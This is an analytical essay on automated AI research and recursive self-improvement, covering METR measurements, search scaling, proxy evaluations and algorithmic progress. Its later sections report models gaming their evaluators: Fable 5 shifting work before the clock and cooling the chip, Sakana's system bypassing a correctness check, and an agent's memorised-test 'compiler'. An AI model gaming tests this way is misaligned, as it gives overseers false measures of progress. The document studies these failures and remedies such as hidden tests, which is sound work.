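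One episode at OpenAI looks more like a closed loop. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol, given a brief prompt, chose training configurations and GPUs and post-trained Luna. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI said that this saved its researchers several weeks. But Sol was training a smaller model, not its own successor, and running a training process is different from finding a better one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts all three GPT-5.6 models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

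### METR's tests of models and researchers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. Time horizons had been doubling about every four months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Gains on tasks that a program can check continued along an exponential trend, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did less well on tasks that depend on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

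Long time horizons are also hard to measure because models cheat. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. At one doubling every four months, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress. METR did not consider either number reliable. It based its conclusion that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research partly on other benchmarks and the long-term trend.

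A time horizon describes a model working alone, but most AI research still involves people and models working together. Measuring their joint performance had been difficult in METR's earlier studies. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first study found AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 20% in early 2025. The follow-up became unreliable largely because more and more programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI.

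METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

The design is close to the decisive test for self-rewriting systems, because both models worked on the same task with the same amount of human time. The result suggests that a newer model makes people faster at improving training code. But Opus 4.6 did not create Fable 5 by itself, so the 1.8 reflects everything Anthropic did between the two models, including using more computing power and the work of its researchers. The figure also comes from a small pilot on one task with a clear score, the kind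 of task on which agents do best.

### The pace of a whole company

None of these tests shows whether a laboratory's models are improving faster overall. To investigate this, METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

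The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how well that evidence supports the conclusion.

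METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away on a simple extrapolation, though he notes that the analysis of bottlenecks was among the redacted material. The extrapolation assumes that the acceleration will continue, but a company that gives all its researchers a useful new tool could also double its pace once and then stay there. To distinguish continuing acceleration from a one-time gain, METR would have to find the pace rising again with later models, by more than the extra computing power could explain.

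## How gains grow with the compute spent on search

To judge how much progress extra computing power can explain, we need to know how much improvement it produces by itself. If each further gain takes many times more computation than the last, adding chips or copies of a research agent will do little to speed up progress.

### The best of N independent tries

The simplest case is random search, in which no try builds on another. If the candidates' quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the expected result depends only on the number of tries:

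| Independent tries | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

If candidates' scores are normally distributed, going from a thousand tries to a million takes a thousand times as much compute but raises the best result's expected lead over the mean by only about 50%. About one candidate in 740 scores more than three standard deviations above the mean, one in 32,000 more than four, and one in 3.5 million more than five. Finding a candidate above four standard deviations therefore takes about 43 times as many tries as finding one above three, and finding one above five takes about 110 times as many as finding one above four. When the number of tries *N* is large, the best result's expected lead grows roughly as √(2 ln *N*).

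In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained 214 random image networks, whose accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the best of a thousand such networks should be about 0.75 points above average, and the best of a million about 1.1. The best of the 214 was 0.53 points above average, slightly less than the 0.63 expected from a bell curve.

However, the bell curve is an assumption. Extra tries continue to produce gains for longer if a few candidates in the search space are far better than the rest, and for less time if quality has a hard ceiling. Nobody has measured how common exceptional methods are among the possible ways to train a large model.

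### Building on earlier finds

A search can gain much more from the same number of tries by starting each round from the best candidate so far. Suppose it divides 1,000 tries into ten rounds of 100, and each round's candidates vary around the previous best as widely as the first round's varied around the average. Each round then gains 2.51 standard deviations on average, for a total of about 25, compared with 3.24 for 1,000 independent tries.

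This is far too generous, because most changes to a good program make it worse and the gains from helpful changes tend to shrink. But even if each round gains only half as much as the one before, ten rounds reach 5.0 standard deviations, slightly further than a million independent tries would. By then the search is nearly finished, because further rounds could never take it past 5.02.

Cumulative search can therefore use compute far more effectively, but its gains can still level off. This happens when helpful changes become rare, when no small change improves the current design, or when the design is close to the best the search space allows.

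### AutoML-Zero at different scales

Real and colleagues ran a long random search of AutoML-Zero's search space and counted the programs that had a lower error than a hand-designed reference. For linear regression, one of the simplest tasks in machine learning, about one program in 10 million did. At 10,000 programs per second, one processor core would need about 17 minutes to find one. On trivial tasks where only one program in a trillion is good, the same core would need more than three years.

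Real and colleagues then gave evolution the same total number of evaluations, divided into small runs of 10,000 programs each. On linear regression, about one evolution run in 200 succeeded, five times the success rate of random search. The fivefold figure slightly understates evolution's advantage, because they counted at most one success per run. The gap widened as good programs became rarer, and on data generated by a neural network, random search found no successful programs. They attribute evolution's success to stepping stones, which are intermediate programs that score better than their parents.

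The supplement to the paper also shows how results changed with computing power. In these tests, each search ran for five days on 10, 100 or 1,000 processes, and the team added improvements to the search method one at a time. The figures are the average accuracy of the best program on new image tasks:

| Search method | 10 processes | 100 processes | 1,000 processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate populations | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.3% |
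| + processes exchange programs | 70.1% | 70.4% | 70.7% |
| + skip programs that behave like earlier ones | 70.2% | 70.6% | 72.4% |
| + half the processes use handwritten digits | 70.4% | 71.0% | 72.9% |
| + stop testing weak programs early | 70.5% | 71.4% | 73.8% |

The top row resembles the best of *N* independent tries, because each process evolves its own programs and never shares them. There, a hundredfold increase in compute improved accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. With all the improvements in place, the same increase improved it by 3.3 points, and going from 100 to 1,000 processes raised accuracy more than going from 10 to 100.

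Returns that rise with scale are unusual, and a threshold may explain them here. An ordinary two-layer neural network scores 75% on these tasks. None of the searches with 10 processes beat that score, but 10% of those with 100 processes did, and 53% of those with 1,000. Accuracy probably jumps once a search discovers how to train a second layer, so larger searches look much better because more of them make that discovery. The curve might flatten again beyond 1,000 processes, the largest number tested.

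Real and colleagues found a steadier pattern in shorter runs with a more restricted search space. A basic version of the search scored 67.1% with one process, 68.1% with 10 and 69.1% with 100, gaining one point for each tenfold increase in compute. The full version scored 69.3% with 10 processes, so improving the search method raised the score about as much as a tenfold increase in compute.

### ASI-ARCH's straight line

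Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported a far more favourable relationship in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. They claimed the "first empirical scaling law for scientific discovery", in which discoveries grow in direct proportion to compute. Their system, ASI-ARCH, uses language models to propose architectures, write the code, train the models and analyse the results. It searches for forms of linear attention, which summarise earlier text in a fixed amount of memory, so that computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than to its square, as in a standard Transformer.

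ASI-ARCH first trained 1,773 designs with about 20 million parameters each, and 1,350 of them beat DeltaNet, a human design. It then trained about 400 of these at 340 million parameters, on a billion tokens each. The team counted 106 as state of the art. The project used about 20,000 GPU-hours, and in the team's plot the running total of state-of-the-art designs rises in close to a straight line with GPU-hours spent.

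The number of discoveries would also rise linearly with the number of attempts if the search never got any better. If 6% of designs meet a fixed threshold, which is roughly ASI-ARCH's rate, another 1,773 attempts will yield about 106 more "discoveries", even if none is better than the first. The best design could be improving as slowly as the best of *N* independent tries. The count also includes near-duplicates, since some architectures have the same name and similar designs.

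The improvements were small. The team trained five of the designs on 15 billion tokens, and the best averaged 48.5% on eight language tasks, compared with 47.8% for Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison. Results from the smallest models were also a poor guide to results from larger ones. The design with the highest test score at 20 million parameters beat Gated DeltaNet, another human design, by 4.1 points at that size but by only 1.3 at 340 million. The design that scored highest at 340 million had beaten Gated DeltaNet by only 0.4 points at 20 million.

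A later version of the paper, retitled *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, includes shorter reruns that track the best score instead of the count. In one, the best score was 2.35 out of 3 after 20 results, was still 2.35 after 100, and had reached 2.52 when the run ended at 120. In another, it rose from 2.35 to 2.55 by the 80th result and then stopped rising. The reruns show occasional jumps between long flat stretches, but they are short, and a third of the score is a language model's rating.

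Critics also objected to the word "law". *ASI Arch Does This Hold Up*, a post submitted to the forum LessWrong, calls the result a local trend drawn from a single graph. The objection is sound, although the forum's moderators rejected the post under their rules on AI-written content. *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) found that growth in simple systems that discover mathematical rules instead followed a power law that levelled off. The fitted values for one system did not carry over to another, so the paper recommends that claims about how discovery scales specify the setting.

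A later paper, *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026), avoids the counting problem by rewarding a new design only for how much it beats the best one so far. Agents based on GPT-6 Astra ran 80 rounds of research on models with 150 million parameters. The best design also beat the human-designed baseline at 1.3 billion parameters.

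These projects are hard to compare. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which describes another search for linear attention, reports a gain over DeltaNet of about one point, nearly three times as large as Mamba2's. But Mamba2's lead over DeltaNet was 0.34 points in that paper and 1.3 points in ASI-ARCH's final comparison. The gap between two fixed human designs therefore varied by about as much as the gains the searches reported.

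### What people paid for each 1%

The nanoGPT speedrun is a rare case where spending on people can be compared with spending on agents. Starting in May 2024, 36 contributors set 77 records in the timed version of the contest, cutting training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. In April 2026, METR classified these records with help from Claude Code. It attributed a factor of 6.7 in the speedup to techniques imported from papers or software libraries, 3.0 to adaptations of existing work, and 1.6 to ideas invented in the speedrun.

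Four of the records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, but said recent human records looked much the same. It is unclear how much the people contributed and how many failed attempts preceded these records.

In a July study, METR estimated that the progress had taken about 1,650 hours of human work, or $250,000 at $150 an hour. Each 1% speedup cost about $200 during the first $50,000 of effort. The cost then rose to about $2,500 and stayed there while training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half.

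Part of the twelvefold rise occurs because the early records mostly applied existing research, and the estimate leaves out the work that produced it. METR estimates that an invented change takes about eight times as many hours per 1% gain as one taken from existing research. If a search begins by collecting published methods, its early results will make further gains look easier than they are.

The stable price afterwards is more surprising, because most accounts of research predict that ideas get harder to find. Two leading contributors told METR that fewer ideas remained, but that their tools and intuition had improved enough to compensate. METR doubts that the price would stay constant over a wider range.

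The estimate is rough, too. The two contributors gave figures for only six records, which took about 140 hours and produced a total speedup of 9.8%. METR used a language model to estimate the hours for the other records, then multiplied the model's figures by 1.58 because the model had underestimated the hours for those six. The estimate also excludes time spent by people who tried and never set a record.

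### The expenditure horizon

METR used this price to define an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on budgets below the horizon and less on budgets above it. For instance, if an agent has found a 1% speedup after spending $2,500, and its progress is slowing, its horizon is $2,500.

METR ran six models on the speedrun, starting from record 78, which took about 86 seconds. Each run could spend up to $10,000, including GPU costs, over five days. METR then reran the agents' best solutions more than 40 times to remove gains due to luck.

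GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but all of it disappeared on retesting. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best with a speedup of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. At the price of human progress, $10,000 would have bought a speedup of about 4%.

The curves for the newer models rose by a similar amount each time spending doubled, so they flattened when plotted against dollars, while the human line stayed roughly straight. METR explains the difference with what it calls an apple-picking model, in which agents can reach only certain kinds of improvement. They find those cheaply and then run out, and a second run mostly finds the same ones again. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, many of which only rearranged a few settings.

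The speedrun's maintainer judged that the changes that produced roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's were fit to merge into the shared code. He described much of the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", though he liked GPT-5.5's redesign of the program that feeds data to the GPUs. GPT-5.5 found that improvement by examining how long each training step took.

The horizons are very sensitive to the assumed price of human work:

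| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR's setup may also have made the agents look worse than they are. Each agent had constant access to 32 GPUs, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks that the agents wasted many of these experiments, but that a more efficient setup would not have raised the final speedup much. The study measured agents working alone, so it provides little evidence about people working with agents.

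The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* calls the results underwhelming but adds that newer models could do better. Prime Intellect's August tests offer some support for this, since Claude Fable 5 was still improving after a week. But the agents in those tests started from a recipe with much more room for improvement, so the tests don't establish Fable 5's horizon on METR's scale.

### More candidates, better proposers or cheaper tests

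Reports of gains from extra compute often combine the effects of testing more candidates, proposing better ones, and using less compute on each test. Sometimes other things change as well, such as the mix of games in DeepMind's larger search for reinforcement learning rules.

Testing more candidates without changing anything else has the weakest record of improving results. It barely helped AutoML-Zero's separate populations, and METR's agents had to double their spending for each further gain of similar size.

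Faster testing helped AutoML-Zero much more than extra processes did. Skipping equivalent programs made the search four times as fast, and stopping weak ones early made it another five times as fast. With 1,000 processes, these two changes contributed 2.6 of the 3.5 points gained from all the improvements. This is probably because faster tests let each line of programs evolve for more generations, while extra processes mainly add more lines. But a faster test also has to be accurate, and weight sharing in neural architecture search often was not.

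Using a better model to propose candidates has the strongest record of improving search, at least since language models replaced random mutation. METR gave every model the same budget, and the older ones produced no gains with $10,000. AlphaEvolve needed thousands of samples where FunSearch had needed millions, although the two systems differed in more than their language models. The way a search uses its model also matters. When Liu, An and colleagues removed the different scientific backgrounds they had given their agents, the search levelled off early, even though the model was the same.

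A search that always uses the same proposer may therefore show steeply falling returns even though a stronger model would get better results from the same compute. But none of these searches produced the stronger models, so the comparisons show how much a better proposer helps without showing whether a search can produce one.

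## When the score used in the search misleads

A test that uses less compute lets a search try more candidates, but the extra candidates help little if the test cannot pick out the good ones. Searches for better training methods use such proxy tests anyway, because a full-size training run for every candidate would take far too much compute.

A proxy can mislead a search in three ways. The score may be noisy, so a mediocre candidate can win by luck. The score may rank candidates differently from the real task, for instance by favouring designs that work well only in small models. Or a candidate may exploit a flaw in the evaluator and score highly without doing the task. Repeating the test reduces noise but doesn't fix the other two problems, because they produce the same wrong answer every time.

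### How much a weak proxy loses

Suppose candidates' true quality and their proxy scores are jointly normal (both follow bell curves), with a correlation of ρ. A candidate that scores *z* standard deviations above average on the proxy is expected to be only ρ × *z* standard deviations above average in true quality. The best of 1,000 proxy scores is expected to be 3.24 standard deviations above average. If the correlation is 0.5, the expected true quality of that candidate is about 1.62 standard deviations above average. A search could get about the same gain by fully testing 12 random candidates and keeping the best.

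| Correlation between proxy and true quality | True gain from the best of 1,000 by proxy | Full tests needed for the same gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 2 or 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | about 12 |
| 0.9 | 2.92 | about 340 |

Whether the proxy is worth using depends on how much compute it takes and how well its scores correlate with full-test scores. If a proxy test takes 1% of the compute of a full test, 1,000 proxy tests take as much compute as ten full tests. At a correlation of 0.5, searching with the 1,000 proxy tests does about as well as searching with the ten full tests. At 0.2 it wastes most of its compute, and at 0.9 it does as well as a search that uses full tests and about 34 times as much compute.

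Testing more candidates does little to make up for a weak proxy. If the correlation stays at 0.5, testing a million candidates would give a true gain of 2.43. Raising the correlation to 0.75 would give the same gain with only 1,000 candidates.

### How well quick scores rank networks

Neural architecture search has the best measurements of real proxies, because its benchmarks record the accuracy of thousands of networks after full training. *Evaluating Efficient Performance Estimators of Neural Architectures* (Ning, Tang and colleagues, 2020) compared these accuracies with two kinds of quick score. One comes from weight sharing, as in ENAS. The other, called zero-cost, needs no training. It is a statistic calculated in a few seconds from a randomly initialised network, usually by passing one small batch of data through it.

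The table gives Kendall rank correlations. A value of 0.38 means the score puts 69% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

| Score | NAS-Bench-201 (15,625 networks) | DARTS search space (10<sup>18</sup> networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with shared weights | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Zero-cost: how differently the network responds to different images | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Zero-cost: a measure based on the network's weights | 0.57 | 0.20 |

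Under the bell-curve assumption, a rank correlation of 0.38 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.56, close to the middle row of the first table. But the assumption overstates how useful the score is, because the best networks matter most in a search and the score is worst at identifying them. When networks in the DARTS space were scored with shared weights, only 13.8% of those ranked in the top 5% belonged there, whereas the bell-curve model would predict more than a quarter. Ranking by loss instead of accuracy raised the 13.8% to 31.0%.

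Some of the errors were systematic. When Ning and colleagues replaced a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged, with a certain kind of convolution, true accuracy rose in 39% of 2,336 cases, but shared-weight accuracy rose in 95%. A search guided by shared-weight accuracy would keep adding convolutions that usually made the network worse.

*Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) found that repeated runs of the same method, differing only in their random seeds, sometimes produced rankings that agreed closely and sometimes produced rankings that were negatively correlated. *NAS-Bench-1Shot1* (2020) found almost no correlation between shared-weight and true rankings in spaces of up to 137,406 networks. Training each candidate separately but stopping early is not necessarily much better, since *FairNAS* (2019) cites an average rank correlation of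 0.474 for one such method.

Zero-cost scores are so quick to compute that they would be very useful if they were reliable. Krishnakumar, White and colleagues (2022), in *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero*, tested 13 of them on 28 tasks, at an average of 2.6 seconds per network. Only a few worked well across most tasks, and counting a network's parameters or calculations often worked as well. Kadlecová (2025), in *Surrogate Models in Neural Architecture Search*, found that one of the leading scores did so well on NAS-Bench-201 because it was almost entirely determined by the number of convolutions in the network. More convolutions help with classifying small pictures, but not with every task. On an image reconstruction task, no zero-cost score had a correlation above 0.2 with network performance.

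### Designs that fall behind as they grow

Architecture benchmarks contain only small networks, so they cannot show whether a ranking holds at the scale of a language model. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained ten architectures at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. One of them was the Evolved Transformer, which Google had found by automated search. The table compares it with the ordinary Transformer on loss, where lower is better, and on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks:

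| Size | Loss: ordinary | Loss: Evolved | SuperGLUE: ordinary | SuperGLUE: Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny (16–19 million) | 2.47 | 2.45 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Small (60–79 million) | 2.02 | 2.04 | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Base (about 220 million) | 1.75 | 1.79 | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Large (0.7–1.0 billion) | 1.61 | 1.62 | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| XL (2.2–2.9 billion) | 1.49 | 1.55 | 81.5 | 78.3 |

A researcher who tested only the tiny models would have chosen the Evolved Transformer, whose lead at that size was small enough to be luck. At the largest size, that choice would have produced a noticeably worse model that took more computation to run.

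The order did not always change with model size. A human-designed variant called Mixture of Softmaxes had a lower loss than the ordinary Transformer at all five sizes, although its largest version needed nearly twice the computation. Small experiments therefore provide some information about large models, but Tay and colleagues advise caution with designs that drastically change the attention mechanism.

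They also found that loss can be misleading. The largest MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention in part of the network with simpler layers, had the same loss as the large ordinary Transformer (1.61) but scored 58.9 on SuperGLUE, compared with the Transformer's 78.3. This matters for searches like those in the nanoGPT speedrun, which score every candidate by its loss. The risk is probably smaller when only the optimiser changes, but lower loss is still a proxy for a more useful model.

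### Exploiting the evaluator

Flaws in an evaluator become more dangerous as a search gets larger. Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 is only average but exploits a flaw that gives it an unbeatable score. A search of 100 candidates has a 1% chance of choosing such a candidate. With 10,000 candidates the chance is 63%, and with 100,000 it is nearly certain. The largest search therefore almost certainly produces no real gain, while the smallest usually finds something useful.

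Language models can make such candidates much more common because they can read about how a test works and reason about its weaknesses. In a 2026 experiment, researchers asked Claude Fable 5 to speed up the record-holding program for training an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which took 1.98 seconds on one GPU. Fable made five attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. The scoring program recorded an improvement of 22.0%. After the researchers removed the changes that only affected the measurement and ran the best solution 200 times, the training time was 1.828 seconds, an improvement of 7.6%. The two figures come from slightly different timing setups, so cheating may not explain the whole difference.

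Fable's legitimate changes improved on the record. It trained on shrunken pictures before switching to full-size ones, which makes the early steps faster. People had long used this technique on larger images, but not in the public CIFAR-10 contest. Fable also used tricks to improve its measured time. It moved some of the work to before the clock started, resubmitted equivalent programs in the hope of getting a faster machine, and paused for a minute so that the chip would be cool when timing began. It often turned to these tricks after finishing its legitimate work, when it received an automatic message to keep improving the score. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also tried to change what the test measured, though less persistently, and neither beat the record.

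Sakana AI had a similar problem in February 2025 with its AI CUDA Engineer, a system that combined evolution with language models to write faster GPU kernels. Sakana announced speedups of 10 to 100 times (Import AI, 2025), but outsiders could not reproduce them. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases.

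Even in Sakana AI's own figures, the typical speedup was far smaller than the headline one. The median was 1.34 times across 250 tasks and 1.52 times across the 186 on which the system succeeded, although individual speedups reached 381 times. It isn't clear whether these medians exclude every kernel that used the flaw. Sakana's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), showed that fake speedups of 50 to 120 times could also pass the checks in KernelBench, a widely used public benchmark.

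Sakana's misleading scores created work for other researchers a year later. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its agents' results with Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, the researchers had to check the kernels Sakana had marked as correct, from fastest to slowest, until they found a legitimate one.

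### How common is it?

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measured how often apparent gains are real. Agents optimised GPU kernels for speed in isolation, and the researchers then put the kernels into complete training programs. In 73.8% of cases, the kernel was faster in isolation but did not speed up training. The equivalent figure for a set of programming contests was 46.8%. For kernels, the gap between success in isolation and success in complete training programs grew as the search went on, from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

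The researchers define reward hacking broadly enough to cover all of these cases, but some may not involve cheating. A kernel that really is faster on its own may not speed up a program that spends most of its time elsewhere. The figures therefore mix cheating with real speedups that didn't carry over to the full program, and do not show how often the agents cheated. The distinction matters less for a self-improvement loop, because a gain that disappears in real use contributes nothing to the next round.

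*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, tested agents on 30 larger programming tasks, such as building a database. Each task had visible tests for each feature and hidden tests that combined the features. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden results grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in project size. In one extreme case, an agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but more searching did not reliably close them.

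### What better evaluation costs

The simplest remedy for noise is to test each candidate more than once. Suppose that random variation between runs is as large as the true differences between candidates, and that the budget allows 1,000 tests. Testing 1,000 candidates once each gives an expected true gain of 2.29 standard deviations. Testing 250 candidates four times each gives 2.52, and testing 100 ten times each gives 2.39. Some repetition helps, but too much leaves too few candidates to choose from.

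Repeating a test takes a lot of compute when the thing being tested is itself a search. In AIDE²'s ignition test, each repetition was a new search, and three per agent were too few to settle the result. Srikanth and colleagues point out that one lucky score can do lasting damage in such a loop, because every later rewrite starts from the wrongly accepted version.

Hidden tests, which AIDE² used to choose among rewrites, make the score harder to exploit. On 38 kernel-writing cases not used in the search, the rate of gains that did not carry over to real training fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the company's human-designed agent. The final agent also included a fix for a scoring script that had been failing every case whenever one crashed. These results are encouraging, but there was no comparison run without hidden tests, so we can't tell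 how much they contributed. Hidden tests take little extra compute, but someone has to write them, and they become less informative as the search uses them to choose among more candidates.

Staged testing deals with differences between small and large tasks. A search might test 1,000 candidates on a small task, the best 100 on a task ten times larger, and the best 10 on one a hundred times larger. Each stage uses the same amount of compute, and the total is 3% of the compute needed to test every candidate on the largest task. Google's search for the Lion optimiser used larger tasks in this way.

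Even a mediocre proxy is useful as a first stage. With a correlation of 0.5, fully testing the ten candidates with the best proxy scores out of 1,000 gives a true gain of about 2.7 standard deviations, compared with 1.62 for picking the candidate with the best proxy score. If the proxy takes 1% of the compute of a full test, the whole process uses as much compute as 20 full tests and gives about the same gain as fully testing 170 candidates without the proxy. However, a design that only becomes good at large scale never gets past the first stage.

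Researchers can also make small experiments more predictive. The best learning rate usually changes as a network gets wider, so settings tuned on a small model can be badly wrong for a large one. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang and colleagues rescaled the initial weights and learning rates of each layer with its width, which keeps the best settings roughly constant. They tuned these settings on a model with 40 million parameters, used them for one with 6.7 billion, and outperformed the published results of a GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% of the compute needed to train the large model. The method works for settings such as the learning rate, but it does not predict which architecture will be best in a large model.

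Asking an agent to check its own work takes little compute but is unreliable. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, prompting the model to review its progress after each apparent improvement reduced false gains on kernels from 78.5% to 59.1%. On the programming contests, false gains rose from 44.1% to 64.8% with the same prompt.

Fixing known flaws helps too. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists common tricks, including programs that compute nothing and rely on an answer already in memory, and tightens the tests. But a list of known tricks protects less against a search system that can find new ones.

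### People rely on small experiments too

One could reply that human researchers have the same problem and have made rapid progress anyway. They also try ideas on small models first, and nearly all the changes to the Transformer that Narang and colleagues retested were human inventions, most of which brought little benefit. Yet small experiments have guided some of the largest training runs. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used no more than a ten-thousandth of its compute, and Muon was used in a speedrun before it was used to train a model with a trillion parameters.

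The reply is right that imperfect proxies do not rule out progress, but it gives less reason to expect that automated search can make progress with them on a much larger scale. A person who tries a dozen ideas is unlikely to hit on one that exploits the test's flaws, and usually has a reason to think each idea will work in a large model. Most engineers would also be suspicious of a hundredfold speedup. A search that tries 10,000 candidates and trusts the highest score has none of these protections, although language models can supply some of them by reasoning about why a change should work.

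Human involvement seems to reduce the problem without removing it. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler built with careful human guidance and found that it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. The gap was 14.5 points, compared with a median of 55 for agents working alone. Nearly all of the compiler's gap came from failing to reject faulty programs, because the tests used during development contained only valid ones.

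### A better searcher needs a better test

If each generation of a self-improvement loop searches better than the last but the evaluator stays the same, the loop also gets better at finding the evaluator's errors. The real gain from each round could level off, or even fall, while the measured scores keep rising. Unlike a shortage of ideas or computing power, this limit would be hard to detect from inside the loop, because the loop measures its progress by those same scores.

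It is unclear how soon this would happen. Stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench, but in the CIFAR-10 experiment the strongest model was also the most inventive at gaming the test. AI systems could also shift the limit by helping to write hidden tests, look for flaws and predict results at larger scales. But some errors only show up in a full-size training run, and those runs use the same computing power that the loop needs for its other experiments. Faster proposals would then speed up progress only to the extent that the laboratory could check them.

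## How much past algorithmic progress came from automated search

Even if automated search often picked the wrong candidate, a few very good finds could account for much of the progress in AI. Checking this requires an estimate of how much algorithms have improved and a record of whether a person or a program found each improvement. Several groups have estimated the total improvement for language models, but none has sorted the improvements this way.

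### Measuring progress in compute

Suppose one training method needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain loss and a second needs 25. The second method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4 over the first. If a third method needs 12.5 units, its gain is 2 over the second and 8 over the first. Because gains multiply, researchers divide the credit using logarithms. The second method gets log 4 / log 8, or two-thirds of the credit, and the third gets one-third.

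Most estimates count any improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the part of growth left over after accounting for inputs.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known estimate. Ho and colleagues used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to fit a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its training data and its year. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023, though later papers usually quote this figure for 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues call it a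 naive extrapolation because their data don't show even a 10,000-fold reduction.

Their formula assumes that every laboratory has equally good algorithms in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that laboratories decide how much data to use partly based on how good their algorithms are, which could bias the estimate in either direction. The formula also estimates a much weaker effect from extra data than controlled experiments do, with an exponent of about 0.04 instead of 0.37. Correcting for this would make the estimated rate of progress about nine times slower and lengthen the halving time from eight months to six years. Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the exponents could differ for other reasons.

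The estimate also depends on the target performance. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the halving time was 7.7 months for image classifiers with 60% accuracy and 0.67 months for those with 88%. The size of a gain might therefore depend on how large or how good the models are. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less compute, but found too few to test this.

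### Two changes and most of the gain

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They started with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain.

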